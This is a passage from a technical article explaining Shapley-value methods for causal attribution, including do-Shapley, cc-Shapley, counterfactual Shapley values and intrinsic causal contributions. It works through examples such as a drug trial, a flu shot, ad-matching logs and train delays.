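Jung and colleagues give a sufficient condition for all the coalitions at once. No variable may share a hidden cause with a variable it directly affects, or be linked to that variable by a chain of hidden causes through other variables. The drug graph meets this condition because, although resistance is a hidden cause of both blood pressure and survival, blood pressure affects survival only through the drug.

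The calculation therefore works without data on resistance. For the drug, we find the survival rate of treated patients at each level of blood pressure and average these rates over the whole population, which gives 0.25. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.40. For high blood pressure, we average these two numbers, weighting them by the 90 per cent of patients with high pressure who get the drug and the 10 per cent who do not, which gives 0.265.

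If instead doctors also tested for resistance, prescribed accordingly and kept no record of the test, resistance would be a hidden cause of both the drug and survival, and the condition would fail. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses two small models to show why no amount of data helps in such a case. In both, a hidden factor U determines X, with X = U. Model A has Y = X − U + noise, and model B has Y = noise. In model A, X and U cancel in every record, so both models produce identical data. But setting X to 1 raises the average of Y to 1 in model A and leaves it at 0 in model B.

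Witter and colleagues also prove that, among the variables that affect the outcome, every coalition's effect is identifiable if and only if each single variable's effect is. With 20 such variables, this means 20 checks instead of more than a million.

Identification also requires that the relevant combinations of values occur in the data. In the shark example, no month combined many shark attacks with low ice-cream sales, so we cannot tell from the records alone what profit such a month would bring. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, add that the interventions must be well defined. "Set blood pressure to high" might not be, since a salty diet and a stimulant could both raise blood pressure but have different effects on survival.

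### Three ways to estimate a coalition's effect

Suppose the records cover 40,000 patients in the same proportions as the drug example. Of the 9,500 patients with high blood pressure, 8,550 took the drug, and all 8,550 survived. Of the other 30,500, 3,050 took it, and 50 of those survived. The raw survival rate among treated patients is 8,600 out of 11,600, or 0.74. Jung and colleagues offer three estimators that remove the bias in this raw rate.

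Inverse probability weighting weights each treated patient by 1 divided by the probability that a patient with the same blood pressure would get the drug. The survivors then count as 8,550/0.9 + 50/0.1 = 10,000 out of 40,000, a survival rate of 0.25.

Regression predicts survival from the drug and blood pressure, then applies the prediction to everyone as if they had taken the drug. Among treated patients, 100 per cent of those with high blood pressure survive, and 1.6 per cent of those without it do. Applying these rates to the 9,500 patients with high blood pressure and the 30,500 without it also gives 10,000 survivors.

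The two methods agree here because a small table gives both the probabilities and the survival rates exactly. With many variables, an analyst has to estimate both with fitted models, which can be wrong. Double machine learning combines the methods by starting from the regression's answer and adding the weighted average of the regression's errors on actual patients. This correction averages 0 if the regression is right, and cancels the regression's error if the regression is wrong but the weights are right. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately accurate models can give a very accurate estimate. The method fits the models on one half of the data and evaluates them on the other half, then swaps the halves.

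Jung and colleagues tested all three estimators on simulated data from three graphs with three causes each, using 100 to 1,000 cases, 50 repetitions and 20 random orders of the causes. The estimators performed about equally well when the fitted models were good. When they deliberately misspecified either the weights or the regression, double machine learning still converged to the true values. Its ranking of the causes had a correlation of 0.8 to 1.0 with the true ranking, compared with −0.74 to 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. The researchers supplied the correct graph in all of these tests, and a wrong graph can bias all three estimators.

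### Too many coalitions

If the causes' effects are additive, each cause's share equals the effect of changing that cause alone, so estimating every coalition is unnecessary. Georgiades and Varnava tested the benefit of using every coalition in simulations with three actions and known effects. They compared the Shapley calculation, which used all eight coalitions, with one that changed one action at a time. With the shares scaled so that their absolute values summed to 1, the mean error was 0.107 for the Shapley calculation and 0.173 for the single-action calculation. The Shapley calculation's advantage disappeared when the effects were additive and was largest when the actions interacted strongly.

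When interactions matter, each coalition may need its own formula and its own fitted models. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* by training a single structural causal model on the data. The user supplies the graph, and training finds equations and noise distributions that reproduce the joint distribution of the data. To estimate a coalition's value, one replaces its members' equations with fixed values and simulates from the model.

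The learned equations need not be the true ones if an effect is identifiable, because every model with the right graph and joint distribution then gives the same answer. In a test on 30 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, the models that fitted the distribution better also gave more accurate shares, and a linear model did badly. The approach lacks the double protection of Jung and colleagues' third estimator, so errors in the fit carry over directly to the shares.

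Parafita and colleagues also reduce the number of simulations. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so {A, B} has the same value as {B}. In general, a member of a coalition is redundant if other members block every path from it to the outcome. The algorithm removes redundant members, then checks whether it already has a value for the remaining set.

In random graphs with up to 20 causes, the fraction of coalitions that still needed a simulation roughly equalled the probability of an arrow between two variables, and was about 10 per cent in the sparsest graphs. With an arrow probability of 0.25, the calculation ran about ten times faster than without stored values and twice as fast as with ordinary storage. The gain was much smaller for a graph with 100 causes and 1,000 random orders, where the time fell from 26 minutes to 21. The average error there was 0.00027,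 though both the simulated world and the model were linear.

Witter and colleagues turned the same observation into an exact method. They call a set irreducible if each member has a path to the outcome that avoids all the others. Every coalition reduces to exactly one irreducible set, and all coalitions that reduce to the same set have the same value. Their algorithm starts from the full coalition and works downwards to find each irreducible set once. For each set, it adds the Shapley weights of the coalitions that reduce to it and multiplies the total by their common value.

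The drug example is a chain from blood pressure through the drug to survival, so it has three irreducible sets: the empty set, blood pressure and the drug. The drug's share is

$$v(\text{drug})-\tfrac12 v(\text{blood pressure})-\tfrac12 v(\varnothing)=0.25-0.1325-0.221\approx-0.10,$$

as before. For a chain of 20 causes, the method needs 21 values instead of 1,048,576. If all 20 causes affect the outcome directly, every coalition is irreducible and the method saves nothing.

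For graphs with too many irreducible sets, Witter and colleagues evaluate a limited number of them, without repeats, and estimate the shares from those. They tested this on a benchmark of real datasets small enough for an exhaustive calculation. With a budget of half the irreducible sets, the median relative squared error of RegressionMSR, an existing estimator, fell from 0.00088 to 0.000011, but that of another, LeverageSHAP, rose from 0.0019 to 0.0048. With the full budget, both versions were exact in nearly all cases but took longer to run.

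These errors measure only the accuracy of the calculation, because the researchers learned each graph from the data and then treated it as true. The graph learned from a dataset of Brazilian houses shows property tax and fire insurance as causes of a house's floor area. Even exact do-Shapley values from such a graph describe the wrong causal relationships.

### When the outcome causes the feature

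The shares for a real outcome and for a model's prediction of it can differ even when the model is as accurate as possible. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake, averaging 60, Y is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and both raise glucose.

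Both features have a do-Shapley value of 0 for diabetes itself, because neither eating breakfast nor changing a glucose reading causes diabetes in this model.

The best possible prediction, however, uses both features. A reading of 120 means a 99 per cent probability of diabetes if the patient has eaten nothing, but less than 1 per cent after 60 units of carbohydrate, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Psychologists and statisticians call a feature like C a suppressor, meaning one that carries no information about the outcome on its own but removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

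For this prediction, high glucose gets a positive causal Shapley value and high carbohydrates get a negative one. If carbohydrates come first in the order, their direct and indirect effects cancel, because a larger breakfast raises the glucose reading by exactly the amount the model corrects for. If glucose comes first, its value stays fixed, so a larger breakfast lowers the predicted probability. The negative value correctly describes the model, but a reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

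Conditional Shapley values for the real outcome also give carbohydrates a negative share. Here the cause is collider bias, which is a correlation between two independent causes that appears when one conditions on their common effect. Martin and Haufe want to give glucose credit for the information it carries while giving carbohydrates none. Their cc-Shapley value, short for "causal context", therefore observes the feature in question but sets the others. The contribution of feature i to coalition S is

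$$E[Y\mid x_i,\,do(x_S)]-E[Y\mid do(x_S)].$$

Setting glucose removes the effects of carbohydrate intake and diabetes on it, so carbohydrate intake still provides no information about diabetes and gets a share of 0. Glucose gets credit because observing it after setting carbohydrate intake provides information about diabetes.

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models and compared a feature's association with the outcome before and after taking a second feature into account. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, conditioning on it often changed the association greatly, while setting its value left the association almost unchanged. In a simulated example, the conditional shares suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes, while the cc-Shapley values suggested that it raises the risk.

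One drawback of cc-Shapley is that a coalition no longer has a single value, because the contribution depends on which member is observed and which ones are set. The shares may not add up to the difference being explained, and the method requires a known graph without hidden common causes. A high cc-Shapley value also doesn't show what to change. For example, glucose gets credit as a sign of diabetes, although lowering the reading would not cure the disease.

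## Asking about the case that occurred: counterfactual Shapley values

An average effect does not identify the cause of a particular event. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues give an example in *Conditional Counterfactual Causal Effect for Individual Attribution*. Poison may have a larger average effect on mortality than unhealthy food, but a person who has died may not have taken any poison. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) says that most statistical research on causation studies the future effects of interventions. The paper instead examines how smoking and asbestos could have combined to cause a lung cancer that has already occurred.

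Do-Shapley values use average effects, so the drug got a share of −0.10 for a patient who took it and survived. Counterfactual Shapley values divide up the difference between what happened to the patient and what would have happened to the same patient otherwise.

### Holding the noise fixed

To stay with the individual case, Sharma and colleagues keep all noise terms at the values they had when the outcome occurred. Let u stand for those values and Y(u) for the observed outcome. Let Y_{s'}(u) be the outcome in the same case if the variables in S had been at their baseline values s'. Then

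$$v(S)=Y(u)-Y_{s'}(u).$$

As with the do-Shapley value, variables outside S respond when those in S change. The difference is that nothing averages over the noise.

Take Joe, the student with encouragement 0.5, homework 1 and a score of 1.5, whose noise terms for homework and score were both 0.75. Suppose that the year before he had no encouragement, did 0.5 of homework and scored 1.0. With that year as the baseline, the coalitions have these values:

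| Set back to last year's level | Homework | Score | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Homework | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Encouragement gets 0.40, the average of 0.45 and 0.55 − 0.20, and homework gets 0.15. The shares add up to 0.55, but Joe's score rose by only 0.50. The remaining −0.05 comes from the score's noise term, which fell from 0.80 last year to 0.75 now. Efficiency here covers only the part of the change that the players produced. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline from similar circumstances, such as the same day of the previous week, so that little of the change comes from noise.

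Joe's equations are linear, so extra encouragement has the same effect on every student. In a linear model, do-Shapley values equal counterfactual Shapley values if the baseline is the population average. The two differ when a cause affects some cases more than others, as the drug does.

Sharma and colleagues adapt the four axioms that Jung and colleagues proposed for do-Shapley values, replacing average outcomes with the counterfactual outcomes of the single case. For example, a variable gets 0 if resetting it would not have changed the outcome in this case, no matter which other variables were also reset. They prove that the counterfactual Shapley value satisfies these axioms, but not that it is the only rule that does.

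### Drawing the baseline from another case

An engineer can compare a system with its state a week earlier, but a patient or a photograph may have no such earlier state. Lee and colleagues instead take the baseline from another case, u', drawn at random from the population. For a set of variables Z, they define the natural total effect as

$$NTE(Z)=Y(u)-Y_{Z(u')}(u),$$

which is the observed outcome minus the outcome in the same case if the variables in Z had taken the values they have in u'. The observations seldom determine u exactly, so Lee and colleagues average this effect over all noise values that are compatible with them, and over the random draw of u'.

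The generalized direct effect of a variable X, given a set Z that does not contain it, is the amount that X adds:

$$GDE_Z(X)=NTE(Z\cup\{X\})-NTE(Z).$$

In any order of the variables, their generalized direct effects add up to the natural total effect of all of them. The counterfactual Shapley value of X is its generalized direct effect averaged over all orders. In the Shapley formula, v(S) is the natural total effect of the variables in S, and a player's contribution to a coalition is the generalized direct effect.

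Lee and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. They prove that the natural total effects of all subsets determine which variables caused the event, and that if any one subset is left out, some pairs of models with different causes cannot be distinguished.

One of their examples concerns a job applicant who receives an offer if a manager refers her or if she passes the interview. At company A she can pass the interview only with a referral, while at company B she can pass without one. She gets a referral, passes the interview and receives an offer at both companies. Suppose there is one manager and one interview, and the baseline is no referral and a failed interview. If only the interview is reset, she keeps the offer at both companies, and if both are reset, she loses it at both. If only the referral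 is reset, she loses the offer at A but not at B. The referral therefore gets full credit at A, while the referral and the interview get 1/2 each at B.

### A single cause with two values

The conditional, do- and counterfactual formulas are easiest to compare when there is only one player. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, and suppose both were 1 in the observed case. For the counterfactual share, draw a baseline value of X at random. If it is 1, nothing changes. If it is 0, the outcome changes only if it would not have happened without X. The share is therefore

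$$P(X=0)\cdot P(Y_{X=0}=0\mid X=1,Y=1).$$

The second factor is Pearl's probability of necessity, the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Zhao and colleagues note that it closely matches the but-for reasoning that courts use.

In the drug example, 71 per cent of patients do not take the drug. With the drug as the only player, a patient who took it and survived gets these values:

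| Shapley value | Formula | Drug's share |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | E[Y given X = 1] − E[Y] | 0.74 − 0.44 = 0.30 |
| Do- | E[Y given do(X = 1)] − E[Y] | 0.25 − 0.44 = −0.19 |
| Counterfactual | P(X = 0) × probability of necessity | 0.71 × 0.3 = 0.21 |

The conditional share again reflects the doctors' choice of patients, while the counterfactual share reflects the drug's benefit to resistant patients like this one.

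### A flu shot and an exam

In another example from Lee and colleagues, Alice gets a flu shot and later catches the flu. One person in ten gets the shot, which never causes the flu. Without the shot, 91 per cent of people would catch the flu, and with it 1 per cent would.

Let Y = 1 mean having the flu. The average of Y is 0.1·0.01 + 0.9·0.91 = 0.82, so the do-Shapley value is 0.01 − 0.82 = −0.81. The conditional value is the same, because nothing affects both who gets the shot and who gets the flu. But Alice caught the flu after the shot, so she must be among the 1 per cent who would catch it either way. The probability of necessity and the counterfactual share are therefore both 0.

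The value −0.81 is correct as an average over people who get the shot. Lee and colleagues count it as a mistake, which it would be if it were a claim about Alice. A vaccinated person who stays healthy would have caught the flu without the shot with probability 0.9/0.99, so the shot's counterfactual share for that person is −0.9·(0.9/0.99), or about −0.82. Such people make up 99 per cent of the vaccinated. For the other 1 per cent, who are like Alice, the share is 0, so the average is −0.81.

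In the exam example, a student's sleep and exam score are the players, and the outcome is whether the student does well in the class, which depends only on the exam score. Half the students have good study habits, which nobody records, and exactly those students sleep well before the exam. Regardless of habits or sleep, a quarter of all students score high and a quarter score low. The rest score high if they have good habits or sleep well.

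If everyone slept well, the share of students who do well would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Once the exam score is fixed, sleep makes no difference. Sleep's do-Shapley value is therefore ½(0.75 − 0.5) + ½·0 = 0.125, and its conditional value is the same.

A student who slept well, scored high and did well must have good study habits, so she would have scored just as high if she had slept badly. Sleep therefore gets a counterfactual share of 0, and the exam score gets the whole 0.5 instead of 0.375. The average benefit of sleep comes entirely from students without good habits. Among those who slept badly and did badly, two-thirds would have done well if they had slept well.

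### Three properties of a good explanation

Lee and colleagues propose three properties that an attribution should have:

- Causal admissibility: a variable gets 0 if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any case compatible with the observations, whatever values the other variables took.
- Explanatory power: a variable gets a nonzero share whenever some causally admissible method would give it one.
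- Normality: if two variables have the same effects, the one whose actual value is more unusual gets the larger positive share.

Admissibility alone would allow a method that gives every variable 0, so explanatory power is also required. Normality reflects people's tendency to blame a forest fire on lightning rather than on oxygen.

Counterfactual Shapley values have the first and third properties, and they have the second except in rare models where positive and negative effects cancel exactly. Conditional and do-Shapley values fail admissibility, as the flu and exam examples show. But admissibility concerns only cases compatible with the observations, including the observed outcome, so an average over the whole population could satisfy it only by chance. For someone who already wants to explain the single case, the theorem is a reason to prefer counterfactual values.

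### Tests on images

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with a standard and a greyscale classifier of coloured digits, the digit 0 was a further test because all zeros in the data are white. Changing the hue of a white digit has no effect, so hue should get no credit for zeros even with the standard classifier. Hue still got some credit under the do-Shapley values, because they average over digits that do have a colour. The counterfactual values were intervals rather than single numbers, and hue's intervals for zeros contained the value 0.

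The researchers also confirmed that the classifiers differed as intended by shifting the hues of 60,000 generated images. The standard classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 18 per cent, while the greyscale classifier's stayed at 99.4 per cent.

Another experiment used photographs of faces from the CelebA-HQ dataset and two classifiers that predict whether a person's mouth is open. One classifier could use the correlation between smiling and an open mouth. Lee and colleagues trained the other on data reweighted to remove that correlation. In their causal model, 90 per cent of people open their mouths exactly when they smile, 5 per cent always have them open and 5 per cent always have them closed.

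One photograph shows the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. In this model, he must belong to the group whose mouths are always closed, so his smile did not affect his mouth and should not affect the reweighted classifier's prediction either. The smile's conditional and do-Shapley values were nevertheless positive, while its counterfactual value was statistically indistinguishable from 0. For the standard classifier, whose prediction can depend on the smile itself, all three values were positive.

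Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 images for each of the four combinations of smile and mouth. The signs of the counterfactual values differed significantly between the two classifiers when the person was smiling with a closed mouth or not smiling with an open mouth. The signs of the conditional and do-Shapley values generally did not distinguish the classifiers. These tests show that the counterfactual values behave as their definition implies when the true causal model is known, but it is rarely known outside such experiments.

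### Tests on an advertising system

Sharma and colleagues wanted to explain changes in the average number of ads that a search engine matches to a query. This average depends on the number of ads and queries in each category, such as clothing or travel. An increase in queries can lower the average even if no query matches fewer ads than before. For example, if 1,000 queries in one category match five ads each and 1,000 in another match one each, the average is 3. Doubling the queries in the second category, with each still matching one ad, lowers the average to 2.33.

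The first experiment simulated 1,000 days with ten categories and changed two categories on the last day, chosen so that one clearly had more influence on the average. A method passed if it gave that category the largest share. Over 20 simulations at each of three noise levels, the counterfactual Shapley value passed nearly every time when ad numbers had changed and 70 to 80 per cent of the time when query numbers had changed. The do-Shapley value, ordinary SHAP and three simpler rules each passed at most half the time.

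This comparison does not isolate the benefit of asking about the single case, because the methods used different models. The counterfactual method modelled each category separately and combined the categories with the known formula for the average. Do-Shapley and SHAP used a model that predicted the overall average directly and less accurately. Sharma and colleagues cite this difference in accuracy as an explanation. A fairer test would give do-Shapley the same category models.

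They then applied the method to about six months of logs from a real system with about 250 categories. A neural network predicted how many ads matched the average query in each category, with a median error of 7.8 per cent. They used each category's prediction error on the day in question as its noise term and held it fixed in the counterfactual calculations. With the same day of the previous week as the baseline, the shares summed to within 0.1 per cent of the actual change on every day they studied.

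On 4 December 2021, the overall average was only about 1 per cent higher than a week earlier, because changes in ad numbers had raised it by 6.5 per cent while changes in query numbers had lowered it by 5.6 per cent. Queries about hobbies and leisure made one of the largest negative contributions, lowering the average by 1.7 per cent. In the logs, over 70 per cent of the extra queries in this category were about cheetahs, because it was International Cheetah Day. Few ads match queries in this category, so the extra queries lowered the average.

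The day after Thanksgiving, the average was 18.3 per cent higher than a week earlier. Changes in query numbers accounted for 13.5 percentage points of the increase, partly because people searched less for health, law and business, which match few ads. The logs record these changes, and the formula for the average explains the direction of their effect. Nobody can confirm the sizes of the shares, because that would require rerunning the day with different queries.

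### What the data can determine

*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) notes that all such methods face a central difficulty because observational data do not determine the joint distribution of a case's outcomes under different values of the cause. We observe Alice's outcome with the shot or without it, but never both.

Two models from Lee and colleagues show how counterfactual Shapley values can differ from conditional and do-Shapley values. In one, a trader bets at random on a stock's rise or fall, the price is equally likely to go either way, and the opposite bet would always have had the opposite result. In the other, someone tosses a coin that has no effect on the trader's return. In both models, the return is positive half the time, whatever the trader bets or however the coin lands. We can't tell the models apart from records or experiments, and the conditional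 and do-Shapley values are 0 in both. But when the return is positive, the bet's counterfactual share is ½·1 = 1/2, while the coin's is 0.

Lee and colleagues prove that, if all variables are binary and every combination of values can occur, observational data alone do not exclude any possible value of any counterfactual share. Experiments help, but usually give only a range. Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome if everyone has the cause, and p₀ the probability if nobody does. If nothing else affects both the cause and the outcome, then

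$$\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right)\le \text{probability of necessity}\le \min\left(1,\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

The lower limit holds because at most a fraction p₀ of the population would have the outcome without the cause. If a larger fraction p₁ has the outcome with the cause, at least p₁ − p₀ of the population must have needed the cause.

For the flu shot, p₁ is 0.01 and p₀ is 0.91, so the limits are 0 and 1. Even a perfect trial would therefore be consistent with any counterfactual share between 0 and 0.9 for Alice's shot. The answer of 0 comes entirely from the assumption that the shot never causes the flu.

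That assumption is an example of monotonicity, which means that introducing a harmful cause never prevents the outcome and introducing a protective factor, like the shot, never produces it. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity for a harmful cause equals the lower limit. Zhao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in most attribution problems but give exercise as an exception, since moderate amounts improve health and excessive amounts can damage it.

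A more detailed record of the case can narrow the range. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, calculate the tightest possible limits when every variable in the model has been observed and there are no hidden common causes. Their simplest example is a chain of three events. To illustrate such a chain, suppose a cooling fault raises the probability that a reactor overheats from 0.3 to 0.6, and overheating raises the probability of a shutdown from 0.2 to 0.8. All three events occurred, and we want to know whether the reactor would have shut down without the fault.

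1. Of the reactors that overheat with the fault, at most 0.3/0.6 = 50 per cent would also overheat without it.
2. Of those that shut down when they overheat, at most 0.2/0.8 = 25 per cent would also shut down without overheating.
3. The probability of a shutdown without the fault is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5·0.25 = 0.625.

The probability that repairing the fault would have prevented the shutdown is between 0.375 and 1. If nobody had recorded the overheating, the lower limit would be 0.32. If we assume monotonicity at both steps, the probability is exactly 0.375.

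These numbers also give limits for the Shapley shares of the fault and the overheating, with a baseline of neither. With monotonicity, the fault alone has a value of 0.375, while overheating alone and both together have a value of 0.75, so the fault gets a share of 0.19 and overheating gets 0.56. Without monotonicity, the fault's share ranges from 0.19 to 0.50 and overheating's from 0.375 to 0.75. Although these ranges overlap, one can still rank the two causes, because overheating gets at least as much as the fault in every model that fits the data.

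In larger models, the assumptions may narrow the range without reducing it to a single value. In a network of five variables, Zhou and Sun bounded one effect between 0.20 and 1.00. Assuming monotonicity for the outcome alone lowered the upper limit to 0.80, and assuming it for the intermediate variables too lowered it to 0.45.

Lee and colleagues find limits for counterfactual Shapley values by training two neural networks as causal models. Both must match the causal graph and the data, but one is trained to minimize the Shapley value and the other to maximize it. In small binary examples, the method reproduced the exact limits given by a formula.

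Zhao and colleagues obtain single numbers by assuming monotonicity and no hidden common causes. They measure the joint effect of a set of causes on one person's outcome. When all the causes in the set were present, this effect equals v(S) with the absence of those causes as the baseline, so the paper's formulas give the values needed for a counterfactual Shapley calculation.

### Blood pressure and other continuous outcomes

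The probability of necessity applies to outcomes that either happen or don't. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables* (Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian, 2024) extends such probabilities to continuous causes and outcomes. *Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much higher or lower one person's outcome would have been.

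The main additional assumption is rank preservation. If a person has higher blood pressure than 60 per cent of people with the same risk factors, they would also have higher blood pressure than 60 per cent of any other risk group if they belonged to it. In a simulated example, blood pressure is spread evenly between 138 and 158 among inactive people with heart disease, and between 108 and 148 among active people without it. An inactive patient with heart disease and a reading of 150 is 60 per cent of the way up the first range. The same position in the second range is 132, so the two risk factors together raised this patient's blood pressure by 18.

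Sharma and colleagues assume additive noise, a special case of rank preservation in which a given change in the causes shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. Rank preservation also allows the shift to vary with a person's rank. It would fail if, for example, exercise greatly reduced one patient's blood pressure but did nothing for another with the same risk factors and the same reading. No dataset could reveal this failure, because each patient appears in it with only one set of risk factors.

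For patients who have high blood pressure and all five recorded risk factors, Luo and colleagues attribute 17.0 units to heart disease, 10.6 to lack of exercise, 4.6 to diet, and 0 to heartburn and chest pain. Ignoring the other variables would give chest pain a probability of necessity of 0.56, because heart disease causes both chest pain and high blood pressure.

Each of these effects is a but-for difference, so they need not add up to the total. They sum to 32 units, but removing all the risk factors at once would lower blood pressure by only about 18. Part of the effect of exercise and all of the effect of diet pass through heart disease, so adding the separate effects counts the effect through heart disease twice. Luo and colleagues do not divide the total among the risk factors, but one could compute the coalition values for a Shapley division under the same assumptions.

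Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, use counterfactuals to explain why an outcome varies across a population. Their idea comes from studies of twins. Imagine giving each person a twin who has the same environment but different genes, and measuring how much the twins' heights differ. In general, they redraw the noise term of one variable, keep all the others fixed, and compute

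$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-Y')}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where Y' is the outcome after the redraw. The result is 0 if the variable's noise never matters and 1 if the new outcome is uncorrelated with the old one.

This measure has the same identification problem, although it is not a Shapley value. Let W and E be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The models Y = W + E and Y = W + W·E produce the same data for W and Y, but W's explainability is 1/2 in the first and 1 in the second. Gao and Zhao assume rank preservation for every variable, which rules out the second model. For many sets of variables, including every set with only one variable, this assumption gives the lowest explainability compatible with the data. Monotonicity also gave the lower limit in the reactor example, so a convenient assumption can make a cause look less important than it was.

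They applied the measure to the incomes of American adults in 1994 and 2018. Depending on the year and age group, education explained between 5.4 and 15.7 per cent of the variation in log income, sex explained between 1.3 and 9.3 per cent, and race explained almost none.

### When the average is the better question

The counterfactual share of a patient's drug or a student's sleep describes a case whose outcome is already known. Someone deciding what to do next doesn't yet know the outcome and needs to know the action's overall effect on the people it would reach. A health authority considering a vaccination campaign should use the −0.81, not Alice's 0. A school should encourage sleep if it helps a quarter of its students, even though it did nothing for those who already slept well.

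The drug would do more harm than good if everyone took it, but its counterfactual share is positive for every patient who took it and survived. A regulator who looked only at survivors' counterfactual shares would approve it. The do-Shapley value has the right sign for this decision, and an experiment can determine it without assuming anything about how the same patient would fare both with and without the drug.

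In a lawsuit over one patient's death or an investigation of one day's system failure, relying on the average can lead to blaming the wrong cause. A range of counterfactual values is more useful in those cases than an exact do-Shapley value, even if the range is wide.

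## What counts as a player: values, mechanisms or noise

After a failure, investigators usually want to know where it started. The Shapley values described so far don't always show this, because a variable that only passes on another's effect can get part or all of the credit. Suppose X2 is a copy of X1 and Y is a copy of X2, all three are 1, and the baseline is 0. There are three ways to divide the change in Y between X1 and X2.

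One way is to set the variables in a coalition to 1 and hold the others at 0. Setting X1 alone then has no effect, because Y copies only X2, which stays at 0. A second way is to let the variables outside the coalition respond, so that setting X1 to 1 also changes X2 and Y. A third way is to make the noise terms the players. The equations are X1 = N1, X2 = X1 + N2 and Y = X2, where N1 is 1 and N2 is 0, its baseline value.

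| Coalition | v(S), others held at baseline | v(S), others respond | v(S), noise terms as players |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shares of X1 and X2 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

The first division shows which variable Y depends on directly, just as marginal Shapley values show an auditor which inputs a model uses. The second, like do-Shapley values, shows how much difference setting each variable makes, which is useful to someone who could intervene on either one. The third shows where the 1 entered the system. X2 gets nothing because it copied X1 correctly and so needs no repair.

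### Intrinsic contributions

Janzing and colleagues developed the third approach in 2021 and call its results intrinsic causal contributions. One of their examples is a railway where trains wait for delayed connections. To put numbers on it, suppose train A arrives 20 minutes late and the timetable allows 5 minutes for changing to train B. B waits, departs 15 minutes late and loses another 3 minutes on the way. Train C then waits for B, which arrives 18 minutes late. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay comes only from the 3 minutes lost on the way, which are B's noise term. Janzing and colleagues argue that this contribution is more useful for improving B's service, because reducing the other 15 minutes means solving a problem with A.

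In another example, three authors write a document in turn, each adding a section and passing the whole text on. An author's intrinsic contribution is the section that author wrote. But the third author could have changed all three sections, while the first could have changed only one, so the third had the most influence as measured by ordinary interventions. Both measures can be useful. If the first section contains errors, one might blame the first author for writing them and the others for not correcting them.

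The general definition applies to a population of cases and measures how much each variable adds to the uncertainty about a target Y. The calculation has three steps:

1. Substitute the equations into one another until Y is a function of the noise terms alone, Y = F(N₁, …, Nₙ).
2. For each set S of noise terms, calculate how much knowing them reduces the variance of Y on average: v(S) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | N_S)].
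3. Average each noise term's contribution over all orders, and assign the result to the variable whose equation contains that term.

The shares are never negative, and they add up to the variance of Y because knowing every noise term leaves no uncertainty about Y. When Y is a category rather than a number, entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, can replace the variance.

Substitution in the equations for Joe's exam score gives Y = 0.9·U_X + 0.4·U_H + U_Y. If each noise term has a variance of 1, encouragement contributes 0.81 to the variance of Y, homework 0.16 and the score's own noise 1.00. The part of homework that encouragement does not explain therefore accounts for 8 per cent of the variation in scores.

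### Changing a variable without cutting it off from its causes

Nobody can set noise terms directly, and often nobody can observe them. Janzing and colleagues therefore use structure-preserving interventions, which act on the observed variable, to justify crediting noise terms. For example, a teacher could look up how much encouragement each student gets, draw a random number from the distribution of U_H, and assign homework equal to half the encouragement plus that number.

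The teacher keeps the homework equation and replaces only its noise, using a known number drawn at random from the noise's distribution. The do-operator would instead replace the whole equation with a fixed amount. The assigned homework keeps its distribution and its relationship to encouragement, so the joint distribution of the records doesn't change. But because the teacher drew the numbers at random, any association between them and the exam scores must be an effect of homework. The teacher needs to know the homework equation and the distribution of its noise, but not any student's noise value.

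Ordinary interventions give different shares. In the chain of copies, X2 still gets half the credit if v(S) is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from setting the variables in S. One could prevent this by always setting a variable's direct causes first, but then a tiny change in one variable's influence on another can cause a large change in contributions. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. If neither coin affects the other, setting the second coin alone leaves Y as uncertain as before, so its contribution is 0. If the first coin has a tiny influence on the second, the rule requires setting the first coin first. Setting the second coin then determines Y, so its contribution is about 1 bit.

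Intrinsic contributions are calculated with the equations held fixed. Janzing and colleagues point out that if train A carried so few passengers that B should not have waited for it, one could reasonably blame B for the whole delay. B's noise term would still be only 3 minutes, because waiting is part of B's equation.

### Root causes of one abnormal case

The same idea can explain a single event. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shopping website that responded extremely slowly to one customer. The site depends on a shipping service, a buying service and a database, all of which were slow for this customer. In this illustration, the website itself gets 58 per cent of the credit for the delay, the database 40 per cent, and the other two services 1 per cent each. The shipping and buying services were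 slow mainly because they were waiting for the database.

The quantity to divide is an outlier score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. With natural logarithms, an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a score of 6.9. The calculation first recovers every noise term from the observed case. Then

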